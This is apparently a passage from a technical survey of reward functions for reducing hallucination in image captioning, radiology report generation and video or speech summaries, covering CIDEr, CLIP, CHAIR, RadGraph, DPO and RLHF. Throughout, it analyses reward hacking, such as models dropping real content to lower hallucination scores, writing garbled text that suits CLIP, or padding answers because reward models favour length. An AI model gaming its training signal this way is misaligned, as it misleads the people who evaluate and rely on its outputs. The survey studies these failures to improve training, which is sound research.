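| VinVL Base, NoCaps | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 | 12.1 → 17.4 |
| OFA Large, NoCaps | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 | 6.4 → 7.1 |

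On COCO, SCST no longer increased hallucination much. The changes were all below one point, and OFA, the strongest of the four models, hallucinated less after SCST. Dai and colleagues say in their summary, without qualification, that SCST makes captions less faithful, though they also say that good pre-training reduces the harm. The summary is right about the unfamiliar images in NoCaps. VinVL gained 4.4 points of CIDEr there, but the share of its captions with an invented object rose by half. OFA also hallucinated more on NoCaps, despite improving on COCO.

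In examples from Dai and colleagues, VinVL correctly described a green waste container "with a face painted on it" before SCST, but afterwards described a picture of a dog on the container. OFA first described a dresser with drawers and then, after SCST, a chest of drawers with a mirror on top, though there was no mirror. Dai and colleagues think SCST leads models to risk more detail, and that the risk is greater when the objects are unfamiliar. The toy calculation is consistent with this, because guessing raises the expected reward whenever the guess matches the references often enough. A strong model's guesses usually do on COCO, and the model then keeps guessing on images where it recognizes less.

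None of the three studies reports coverage alongside CHAIR for its SCST comparisons, so it is unclear whether the SCST captions also contained more correct detail. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between average caption length and hallucination across their models, so length alone probably does not explain the differences. An experiment by Dai and colleagues with next-word training shows why coverage matters. After extra training on Visual Genome, a dataset of short captions that each describe one part of an image, a model's CHAIRs on the unfamiliar NoCaps images fell from 33.5 to 13.9. Its captions also named 0.24 fewer objects on average, enough to account for the whole fall if the missing objects were mostly invented. CHAIR does not measure how many of the missing objects were real.

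## Rewards that compare the caption with the image

CIDEr can favour a caption with an invented object because its score doesn't depend on the image. Researchers have therefore also tried rewards tied more closely to what the image shows. Some use a model that processes the image itself. Others check the caption against the image's reference captions or a list of the objects in the image. Used alone, each of these rewards also gave high scores to bad captions, so researchers added further terms.

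### Image-text similarity

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, took their reward from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on a very large collection of images and texts from the web. One encoder turns the image $I$ into a vector $f^I(I)$, and the other turns the caption $c$ into a vector $f^T(c)$. The reward is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5:

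$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \cdot \max\left(\frac{f^I(I) \cdot f^T(c)}{\lVert f^I(I) \rVert \, \lVert f^T(c) \rVert},\, 0\right).$$

Training follows SCST, except that beam search produces the caption that is compared with the greedy one. The score needs no reference captions. Some rewards from 2017 and 2018 had already used the image, by testing whether a retrieval model could find it from the caption. But Cho and colleagues note that stable training with those rewards required carefully balancing them against similarity to the references.

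This reward favours distinctive detail because CLIP is trained to give an image a higher similarity to its own text than to the texts of other images. For one picture, the CIDEr-trained model generated "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which fits thousands of photographs and so does little to single out any of them. The caption from a model trained on CLIP similarity plus a grammar term also included a blue sign, which none of the five reference captions mentions.

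Rewarding only CLIP similarity made the captions ungrammatical, because CLIP's training did not require it to learn which words can follow others. The caption for a picture of an airport ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". In the table, retrieval is the share of captions for which another CLIP model ranks the correct image first.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Retrieval (%) |
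|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

The garbled captions easily beat human captions, which reached only 29.5% on the retrieval test. The test also uses CLIP, so the result mainly shows that the garbled captions suit CLIP. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also reports repeated words and broken grammar with CLIP-based rewards.

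To make the captions grammatical, Cho and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell reference captions from copies damaged by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. Its output $g(c)$ is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical, and the new reward is $2 \cdot \text{CLIP-S} + g(c)$. The CLIP-S values in the table differ by at most about 0.1, which changes the reward by about 0.2, while $g(c)$ can change it by up to 1. The penalty for bad grammar can therefore be much larger than any gain in CLIP-S. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) dealt with the same problem by adding a text-only likelihood and a penalty for repetition.

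Ten raters per criterion then compared captions for 50 images. Overall, they preferred the model with the grammar term to the CIDEr-trained one by 51% to 31%. They also preferred it to the model trained only to predict the next word, by 49% to 42%, but that gap could be chance with so few images. On relations between objects, these two models were nearly tied (44.6% to 44.2%). Cho and colleagues did not measure hallucination. Their new test set, FineCapEval, measures how many words from human descriptions of the background, objects and relations appear in a caption, so an invented detail does not lower the score.

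### What a similarity score misses

CLIP reduces the whole caption to one vector, which a wrong number or a reversed relation may hardly change. For example, "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" contain the same words. The grammar term cannot distinguish them, because both are grammatical and the network that computes it does not receive the image. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, all five references describe a single elephant, but the model trained on CLIP-S alone wrote "two adult adult and baby elephant". The CIDEr-trained model also described two elephants, so the similarity reward failed to remove the error but may not have caused it.

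*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards are easy to hack because CLIP poorly captures how the parts of a scene fit together. Its own tests of the CLIP reward, with GRPO and newer models, gave more mixed results. On 500 COCO images, the F1 score for objects fell slightly for LLaVA-1.5 (67.6 to 66.7) and Qwen2-VL (69.5 to 69.0) but rose for Qwen2.5-VL (65.4 to 68.3). F1 for attributes such as colour rose by five to eight points for the two Qwen models. Accuracy on questions about relations rose from 20.5% to 26.5% for Qwen2-VL and stayed at 23.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. Another reward, based on whether the caption retrieves images similar to the original, raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 44.2%, so the model could describe many more relations than it did after training with the CLIP reward. Because F1 reflects both invented and omitted details, these results do not show which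 of the two changed.

### MOCHa and OpenCHAIR

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, made hallucination an explicit part of the reward. Their method, MOCHa, sums two equally weighted scores, one for fidelity and one for adequacy. For fidelity, a language model trained to recognize contradictions estimates the probability $p$ that the caption contradicts a reference caption, and the score is $1 - 2p$, averaged over the references. They measure adequacy (sufficient detail) with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in the caption and the references. A third term penalizes drift from the starting model. They train with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

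Both scores compare the caption with the references, not with the image. A caption that mentions a man where the references have a woman contradicts them, but one that adds a bench they do not mention may not. The fidelity score can therefore miss the kind of invented detail that CIDEr allowed.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also built a test, OpenCHAIR, that covers about 2,400 object types, compared with CHAIR's 80. A language model wrote about 5,000 captions with rarer objects, and an image generator drew a picture for each. After a model captions these pictures, a program extracts the concrete objects it names. A language model then judges from the original caption whether each object is in the picture, and the score is the share judged absent. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *AdaIAT* (2026). If a picture shows a child playing the drums and the caption describes a man playing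 the guitar, OpenCHAIR counts two errors. CHAIR counts none, because it treats both man and child as "person" and has no guitar on its list.

However, OpenCHAIR also raises many false alarms. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked 428 objects by hand for each of four captioning models and each test. Added up, their counts show that OpenCHAIR caught 197 of 199 invented objects but also flagged 167 that were in the picture, so nearly half its flags were wrong. CHAIR caught 31 of 45 and wrongly flagged eight. OpenCHAIR's false alarms occur because a generated picture contains things its short caption leaves out. A model can therefore lower its OpenCHAIR score by naming fewer of these objects.

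MOCHa's gains were modest. OpenCHAIR fell for all four models tested, by 0.4 points (BLIP-2, 17.0% to 16.6%) to 1.8 points (GIT, 24.7% to 22.9%), while CIDEr stayed level or rose. Neither OpenCHAIR nor CHAIR was part of the reward, so the drop in OpenCHAIR is better evidence of reduced hallucination than a higher fidelity score would be. Another experiment removed parts of the reward for one model, BLIP-Large. The OpenCHAIR values in that experiment are all higher than in the main results, so they can safely be compared only with each other.

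| Reward | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | OpenCHAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 138.4 | 3.5 | 27.0 |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 3.1 | 25.9 |
| Without fidelity | 142.3 | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Without adequacy | 132.9 | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| Without drift penalty | 98.9 | 1.9 | 24.1 |

Without the fidelity score, the captions match the references more closely but include more invented objects, similar to what Rohrbach and colleagues found for CIDEr training. The model in the last row has the best hallucination scores but writes the worst captions. It described a still life with oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher as "a painting of some items". This caption is nearly useless, but because it is true, neither CHAIR nor OpenCHAIR penalizes it.

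### CHAIR as the reward

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP directly on the hallucination metric, using PPO with a drift penalty and prompting for detailed captions. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only 20 vectors placed before the instruction.

The obvious reward is $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model can exploit it by mentioning fewer objects. Their remedy, the Object Consistency Score (OCS), combines this precision with coverage of the image's objects. If a caption names $n$ different objects, $k$ of them correctly, and the image contains $m$, then

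$$1 - \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{OCS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}} = \frac{2k}{n + m}.$$

The earlier example of an image with six objects shows the difference.

| Objects in the caption | $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| person, bench, bicycle, backpack (absent) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| person, bench | 1.00 | 0.50 |
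| all six, plus backpack and handbag (both absent) | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The formulas also show when guessing raises the expected reward. Suppose the model could name one more object, which is present with probability $q$. Under $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, the expected reward becomes $(k+q)/(n+1)$, which is higher only if $q$ exceeds the caption's current precision. If that precision is 93%, adding an object helps only if it is more than 93% likely to be present. If the caption has no errors, adding any uncertain object lowers the expected reward. Under OCS, a guess helps if $q > k/(n+m)$, a threshold equal to half the current score. At an OCS of 0.8, naming any object more than 40% likely to be present raises the expected reward, so OCS restores some of the incentive to guess.

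The exploit appeared in training as predicted.

| Reward | CHAIRi (%) | CHAIRs (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 |
| $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ | 6.3 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| OCS | 6.8 | 17.8 | 70.2 |

With $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ as the reward, the model named less than a third as many real objects as before. Training on OCS gave nearly the same CHAIRi and kept almost all the coverage. For every 100 listed objects in the images, these averages imply about 27 invented ones before training and about five after training on OCS. Shorter captions with fewer real objects cannot explain this drop. Perhaps the incentive to guess had little effect because the model was seldom unsure about such common objects. However, each result comes from a single training run.

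The reward needs a list of the objects in each image. For the main COCO results, this list came from the dataset's annotations, so the reward didn't process the image itself. Most images have no such annotations. When Nguyen and colleagues used an object detector instead, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 22.3%, compared with 17.8% when they used the annotations. (The starting figure differs slightly from the table's because it depends on the wording of the prompt.) The detector recognizes only the 80 object types that the annotations cover.

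### Testing on the reward's own metric

CHAIRi is one minus the precision in OCS, so Nguyen and colleagues' main hallucination result uses the quantity they trained on. The test images were new to the model, and the drop in invented objects of the listed types is real, but it doesn't establish that the model invents less in general. Their other hallucination tests don't establish this either. On Visual Genome, a dataset with more objects per image, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 72% to 43%, but the reward and the test extracted objects in the same way. Applying the method to LLaVA lowered CHAIRi from 22.5% to 7.7%, but this again uses the quantity they trained on. SPICE, which also covers attributes and relations and was not in the reward, barely changed (10.9 to 11.0).

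Captions also became shorter, from 110 to 81 tokens on average. Nguyen and colleagues say that the removed material was mostly invented or redundant. Coverage supports this for the 80 object types, but it does not measure whether correct colours, numbers or positions were also lost. In one of the paper's examples, the original model described a pair of zebras fighting, and the trained model described several zebras, some running around the field. The captions differ in the number of zebras and what they are doing, but both get the same credit for "zebra".

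An experiment by Ben-Kish and colleagues shows that a method can improve CHAIR scores without improving OpenCHAIR scores. They tested TLC-A, which chooses among candidate captions according to the model's confidence in words for COCO's objects, and set its threshold to give the best CHAIR scores. For BLIP-Large, CHAIRs fell from 3.5% to 2.8%, but OpenCHAIR stayed at 19.2%. MOCHa lowered CHAIRs less, to 3.1%, but also lowered OpenCHAIR to 18.3%. TLC-A involves no reinforcement learning, but a reward limited to the same object list could have the same weakness. Many hallucinated objects can fall outside that list. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) found 30.8% more hallucinated objects on NoCaps images with a metric that has no fixed list than with CHAIR.

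Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, provide a partly independent test of training on CHAIR. They sampled two answers from LLaVA-1.5, used a detector's object list to find the one with the lower CHAIRi, and trained the model on such pairs with DPO. They then tested it on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 other images annotated by people. CHAIRi fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, so the improvement carried over to new images and human labels, although the test still counts only objects. Coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. When the model was allowed to drift further from its starting point, it invented fewer objects but also covered less, as expected from a training signal with no coverage term. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which checks captions claim by claim, likewise found that rewards giving one overall score reduced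 hallucination partly because captions left things out.

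## Summaries and reports from scans, video and speech

A radiology report summarizes a scan in a few sentences, many of them close to standard phrases. "There is a pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "there is no pleural effusion" differ by one word, so a metric based on word overlap gives them nearly the same score. Researchers therefore designed rewards that compare clinical facts. In these reports, hallucinations are usually false findings and omissions are missed findings.

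### Matching the findings in a reference report

*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used SCST with two such rewards. For the first, a program extracts the names of diseases and body parts from the model's report and the radiologist's, and the reward is the F1 score between the two sets. In one example, the model describes a left-sided pleural effusion that the radiologist's report rules out, but it still gets credit for "pleural" and "effusion" because both reports contain those words.

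The second reward adds a check for contradictions. For each extracted name, the program takes the sentence containing it and finds the most similar sentence in the other report. A trained classifier then decides whether the two sentences contradict each other. If they do, the name no longer counts, which removes the credit for the invented effusion. However, the classifier labelled only 77.8% of radiology test pairs correctly.

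Miura and colleagues gave each factual reward the same weight as BERTScore and kept the next-word loss at a small weight. They tested on 2,347 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They used CheXbert, a program that extracts diagnoses from report text, to compare the model's reports with the references on five common conditions. The last two columns of the table are derived from precision and recall and show the errors per 100 conditions present in the references.

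| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43 | 59 |
| CIDEr | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 51 | 49 |
| BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 78 | 33 |
| BERTScore and entity match | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 85 | 27 |
| BERTScore and contradiction check | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 64 | 35 |

F1 rises by 12 points, but the total number of errors hardly changes (102 in the first row, 99 in the last), mostly because the model missed fewer findings but reported more false ones. False findings nearly doubled with the entity reward, and the contradiction check reversed about half of that increase. BERTScore alone accounts for most of the increase, but the entity reward also encourages guessing, as the Object Consistency Score does. At this model's entity score of about 0.4, a guess raises the expected score if it is more than about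 20% likely to match the reference.

Miura and colleagues rebuilt an older model, which was trained on CIDEr and a clinical-accuracy reward. It erred in the opposite direction, reporting about 9 false findings and missing about 81. Its F1 was only 29.2, but it made the fewest errors in total.

Two radiologists also compared 100 pairs of reports. They preferred the BERTScore model in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen, an earlier model trained only to predict the next word, in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. This test provides little evidence about the factual rewards, because neither model had been trained with them. The radiologists also judged how closely each report matched the reference report, not the X-ray.

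Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used an extractor that turns a report into a graph. The extractor was trained on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports annotated by radiologists. The graph labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and links it to related items, such as an opacity to the lobe where it lies. Because "effusion, present" and "effusion, absent" are different items, the reward needs no separate contradiction check.

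The strictest version of the reward credited a relation only if its type and target matched the reference. Only 20.4% of the model's relations met this standard, and CheXbert F1 rose from 44.8 to 51.4. A looser version, which required only that an entity have some relation in both reports, raised F1 to 62.2. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the strict reward too often penalized relations that were partly right.

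With the looser reward, precision for observations labelled present rose from 26.6% to 33.6%, and recall rose from 15.7% to 29.8%. But recall for uncertain observations fell from 3% to zero. The model turned about 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain into definite statements. Miura and colleagues show the same fault in a report that asserts mild pulmonary edema where the radiologist wrote that it "cannot be excluded".

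Two radiologists who could see the X-rays compared reports from Delbrouck and colleagues' model with reports from Miura and colleagues' older, contradiction-checked model, for up to 100 patients. On average they preferred Delbrouck and colleagues' model, though not consistently. Each radiologist gave one overall preference per pair, so the result does not show whether that model invented less or omitted less.

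### GRPO with clinical metrics

More recent work often uses GRPO, with a wide range of rewards. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) still rewards BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr. *EditGRPO* (2025) uses clinical metrics but not GREEN, a judge model that counts clinically significant errors. GREEN agrees better with human judgments, but it is slow and takes a lot of compute.

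Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on the same model in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. Their main reward, RadCliQ, combines BERTScore, CheXbert label similarity, and RadGraph-F1, which measures the overlap between RadGraph's graphs. GLEU is a word-overlap metric.

| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
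|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 alone cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered the other scores, which Gundersen and colleagues consider a strong sign of reward hacking. Delbrouck and colleagues had avoided this problem by adding BERTScore and the next-word loss. They warned that an entity reward alone would produce ungrammatical lists of medical terms.

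GREEN was not part of any reward, so its rise is some evidence of a broader improvement. But it rose most when the reward was GLEU, which has no clinical component, and it tends to be higher for longer reports. The clinical reward therefore had no clear advantage over plain word overlap here. None of these scores separates false findings from missed ones.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained a model called UniRG-CXR in two steps. They first rewarded the three parts of RadCliQ, then added a reward of $1/(\text{errors} + 1)$, where a language model counts the clinical errors relative to the reference. The error count fell steadily during training with this term and fluctuated without it, but this is again a gain on the training reward.

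Their human evaluation is more informative because the four radiologists had the current and previous X-rays and counted the two kinds of error separately. The table gives the average number of clinically significant errors.

| Model | False findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| MedVersa | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| GPT-5 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedGemma | 0.533 | 1.283 |

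UniRG-CXR invented the fewest findings and also missed the fewest, so it did not avoid false findings simply by reporting less. It still missed three times as many findings as it invented. The comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the other systems differ in design and training data, and the radiologists did not rate the version of UniRG-CXR from before that training.

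### What a reference report lets through

All the rewards described so far compare two texts and never use the scan. Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scans, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged". A model that receives only the current X-ray has no information about what has changed, but it is still rewarded for repeating such phrases. In one of Delbrouck and colleagues' examples, the reward-trained model wrote that there was no relevant change and that the support devices were in constant position. The reference contained similar statements, and the model's report received a reward of 52.6%, twice that of the report from next-word training.

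Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model to stop inventing references to earlier exams. They used GPT-4 to remove such references from about 20,000 reports, then used DPO to train the model to favor the edited version of each report over the original. Standard DPO penalizes the unwanted sentences in the original along with the many correct ones that both versions share, so they also tried giving sentences without references to earlier exams a weight of one half or zero.

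The first column of results below is an automatic count over 1,383 test reports. For the other columns, a radiologist or trainee compared reports for 33 patients with the references.

| Training | Lines citing an earlier exam | Same, expert count | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Next-word training on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, all sentences equal | 0.42 | 0.52 | 64% |
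| DPO, other sentences at half weight | 0.28 | 0.30 | 85% |
| DPO, other sentences ignored | 0.39 | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO greatly reduced false references to earlier exams, whereas next-word training on the edited reports barely did. But this did not make the rest of the report more accurate. The version that cited the fewest earlier exams had the most reports with major errors, 28 of 33 compared with 21 for the original model. The difference of seven reports could be partly due to chance, although that version's RadGraph-F1 also fell significantly on the original references.

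A reference can also leave out a finding that the scan shows. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion and a small nodule, but the radiologist mentions only the effusion. A model that also mentions only the effusion gets an entity score of 1, while one that correctly reports both gets 0.67. The reward then teaches the model to copy the radiologist's omission. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two texts cannot reveal a finding that both omit.

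Some metrics detect omissions poorly even when the reference is complete. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of reports on the same X-ray and checked whether each metric gave the higher score to the report in which radiologists had counted fewer errors. Chance accuracy was 50%. RadGraph-F1 was right 67.2% of the time for false findings but only 49.7% for omissions. CheXbert-F1 did better on omissions (63.6%) than on false findings (56.2%, not significantly above chance), and BERTScore was not significantly above chance on either. These metrics closely resemble the components of the RadCliQ reward. Combining them makes sense, but some of the components are still weak.

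RadRef uses a vision-language model to estimate the probability of each of 69 findings from the X-ray, and a language model to list which findings the report asserts, denies or leaves out. If the estimated probability is $I$, asserting the finding scores $I - 0.75$, denying it scores $0.25 - I$, and leaving it out scores zero, before weighting for confidence and clinical relevance. Asserting a finding therefore raises the score only when its estimated probability is above 75%, a much stricter threshold than the 20% in the entity example.

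RadRef was right 69.8% of the time for false findings and 70.2% of the time for omissions. Schwartz and colleagues used it for evaluation, not training. If it were used as a reward, it would pass the image model's mistakes on to the model being trained. It also does not check which side a finding is on or how severe it is.

Other work brings the image into training. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supervises the regions and findings that the model identifies as well as the final report. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings. A language model that sees only the checklist judges whether a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" is true, and the reward is 1 if it judges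 correctly. The X-rays come in pairs whose labels differ only on the finding in that sentence, so a model that ignores the image and fills in the same checklist for both can be right for only one of them.

On new patients, the ability to tell the two X-rays apart improved by 12.6 points when measured by a rule-based check and by 11.8 points when measured by a medical model not used in training. But the labels came from radiologists' reports, so an error in a report could affect both training and testing.

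This experiment also shows why omissions are hard to count. If a checklist does not mention effusion, there may be none, or the model may have skipped it. Eight language models accepted correct sentences such as "no effusion" about unmentioned findings at rates ranging from 1% to 97%. During training, a program entered every unmentioned finding as absent, so the model lost nothing by leaving out findings that were truly absent. After training, one of the three models listed 7.6 findings on average, down from 10.4, while the other two listed more than before.

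### Video and speech

Evidence on faithfulness is much easier to find for radiology than for summaries of video or speech. Some video methods only select frames, so their summaries can leave out important events but contain no written statements that could be false. *Unsupervised Transcript-assisted Video Summarization and Highlight Detection* (2025), for example, rewards selections that are varied, represent the whole video and cover informative parts of the transcript.

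*Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding* (2026) trains a model to summarize a video before answering a question about it. The reward combines the correctness of the answer with the summary's similarity to the model's other summaries of the same video, which should agree because the video's content is fixed. This discourages a hallucination that appears in only one summary. But agreement measures consistency, so it can also reinforce a hallucination that most of the summaries share. For example, if most summaries of a playground scene mention a ball that isn't there, a summary without the ball loses reward.

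*Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports reward hacking in a model that learned from a teacher model's scores. Some summaries with repeated phrases or hallucinations still received high scores. To correct this, the model was then trained with DPO on pairs of summaries of the same recording, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better one. The rejected summaries often had these faults, but because GPT-4.1 made only one overall choice per pair, a fluent summary with a small invented detail could still be preferred to an accurate but clumsy one.

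## 2023 and 2024: rewards learned from human and AI preferences

A caption metric or a list of objects penalizes only the errors it was designed to detect. A person comparing two answers can also notice a wrong colour or count, and can choose the better answer without having to write a correct one. In 2023 researchers began training vision-language models on such choices, as developers of text chatbots already did, and by 2024 they were using other models to make many of the choices. Hallucination rates fell sharply on several tests, but later retests showed that the models had also stopped mentioning many objects that were in the picture.

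### From choices to rewards

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use. It assumes that every response $y$ to an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

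A response whose reward is one point higher is chosen 73% of the time, whether the two rewards are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102. Choices therefore give information only about the differences between rewards.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Sun and colleagues made theirs from a vision-language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number after the end of the response. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

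$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The fitted reward model can then score responses that no annotator has read. Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, raises the average of this score minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that the problem with the drift penalty has an exact solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best possible model is

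$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the input, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities:

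$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the response $y$.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight on this update starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the annotator's choice. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response ten times as probable as it was and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (\ln 10 + \ln 10) = 0.46$, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 61% and reduces the weight to 0.39.

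DPO uses sequence-level preferences to adjust the probabilities of responses collected beforehand. Unlike reinforcement learning with sampled rewards, it does not generate or score new responses during a training step. Of the four works below, only LLaVA-RLHF trains with reinforcement learning. The other three use DPO or a variant.

### LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model with extra facts

Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers about images. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. Both answers came from LLaVA-SFT+, a version of LLaVA with additional next-word training on human-annotated data. PPO training then used about 72,000 other prompts, mostly questions from conversations about images.

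In early experiments the reward model often failed to detect hallucinations because it had started from the same vision-language model it was supposed to correct, and was also poor at interpreting images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it facts in text form, both while it learned from the comparisons and while it scored new answers. For COCO images these were the five human captions, and for some multiple-choice questions they were written explanations of the right answer. If an answer mentions a bus and none of the five captions does, the reward model can treat the mismatch as evidence of a hallucination, even if it cannot tell from the image whether a bus is there.

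The full method, Fact-RLHF, also gives two points for a correct answer where an answer key exists and adjusts the reward for length. At 200 tokens, a detailed description loses 8.9 points, an answer to a general question loses 2.2, and an answer to a complex reasoning question gains 0.6.

The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality relative to GPT-4's answers. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6 and reflect both hallucination and informativeness.

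| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ (next word only) | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, small reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, large reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF, large reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF with the large reward model improved general quality by seven points but did not improve the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to get higher rewards by writing longer answers. Fact-RLHF raised both scores, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the length adjustment.

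Even that improvement is doubtful evidence of less hallucination. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination went from 67% before Fact-RLHF to 68% after it for the smaller model, and from 55% to 57% for the larger one. With 96 questions, these changes amount to one or two answers, so the higher score presumably came from more informative answers. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the smaller model answered "yes" less often (41.8%, down from 47.1%), but its average accuracy hardly changed.

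GPT-4 judged the answers for both benchmarks in the table. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) later had people check answers to the MMHal-Bench questions. The checkers found hallucinations in 65.6% of answers from the larger LLaVA-RLHF model and 52.1% of answers from LLaVA 1.5, which uses the same underlying language model but no preference training. The two systems also differ in their other training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

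### What a choice between whole answers can teach

An annotator's choice between two long texts provides one bit of information. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between the texts into what the annotator cares about, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Training cannot directly separate these three.

Length is the easiest shallow feature for a reward model to learn. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs because longer answers are usually more helpful. A reward model that cannot detect hallucinations can still predict 60% of the choices by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher. Reinforcement learning on this reward then trains the model to write longer answers, even when it has nothing further to report about the image. Sun and colleagues' ablation fits this account, and they note that the longer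 answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

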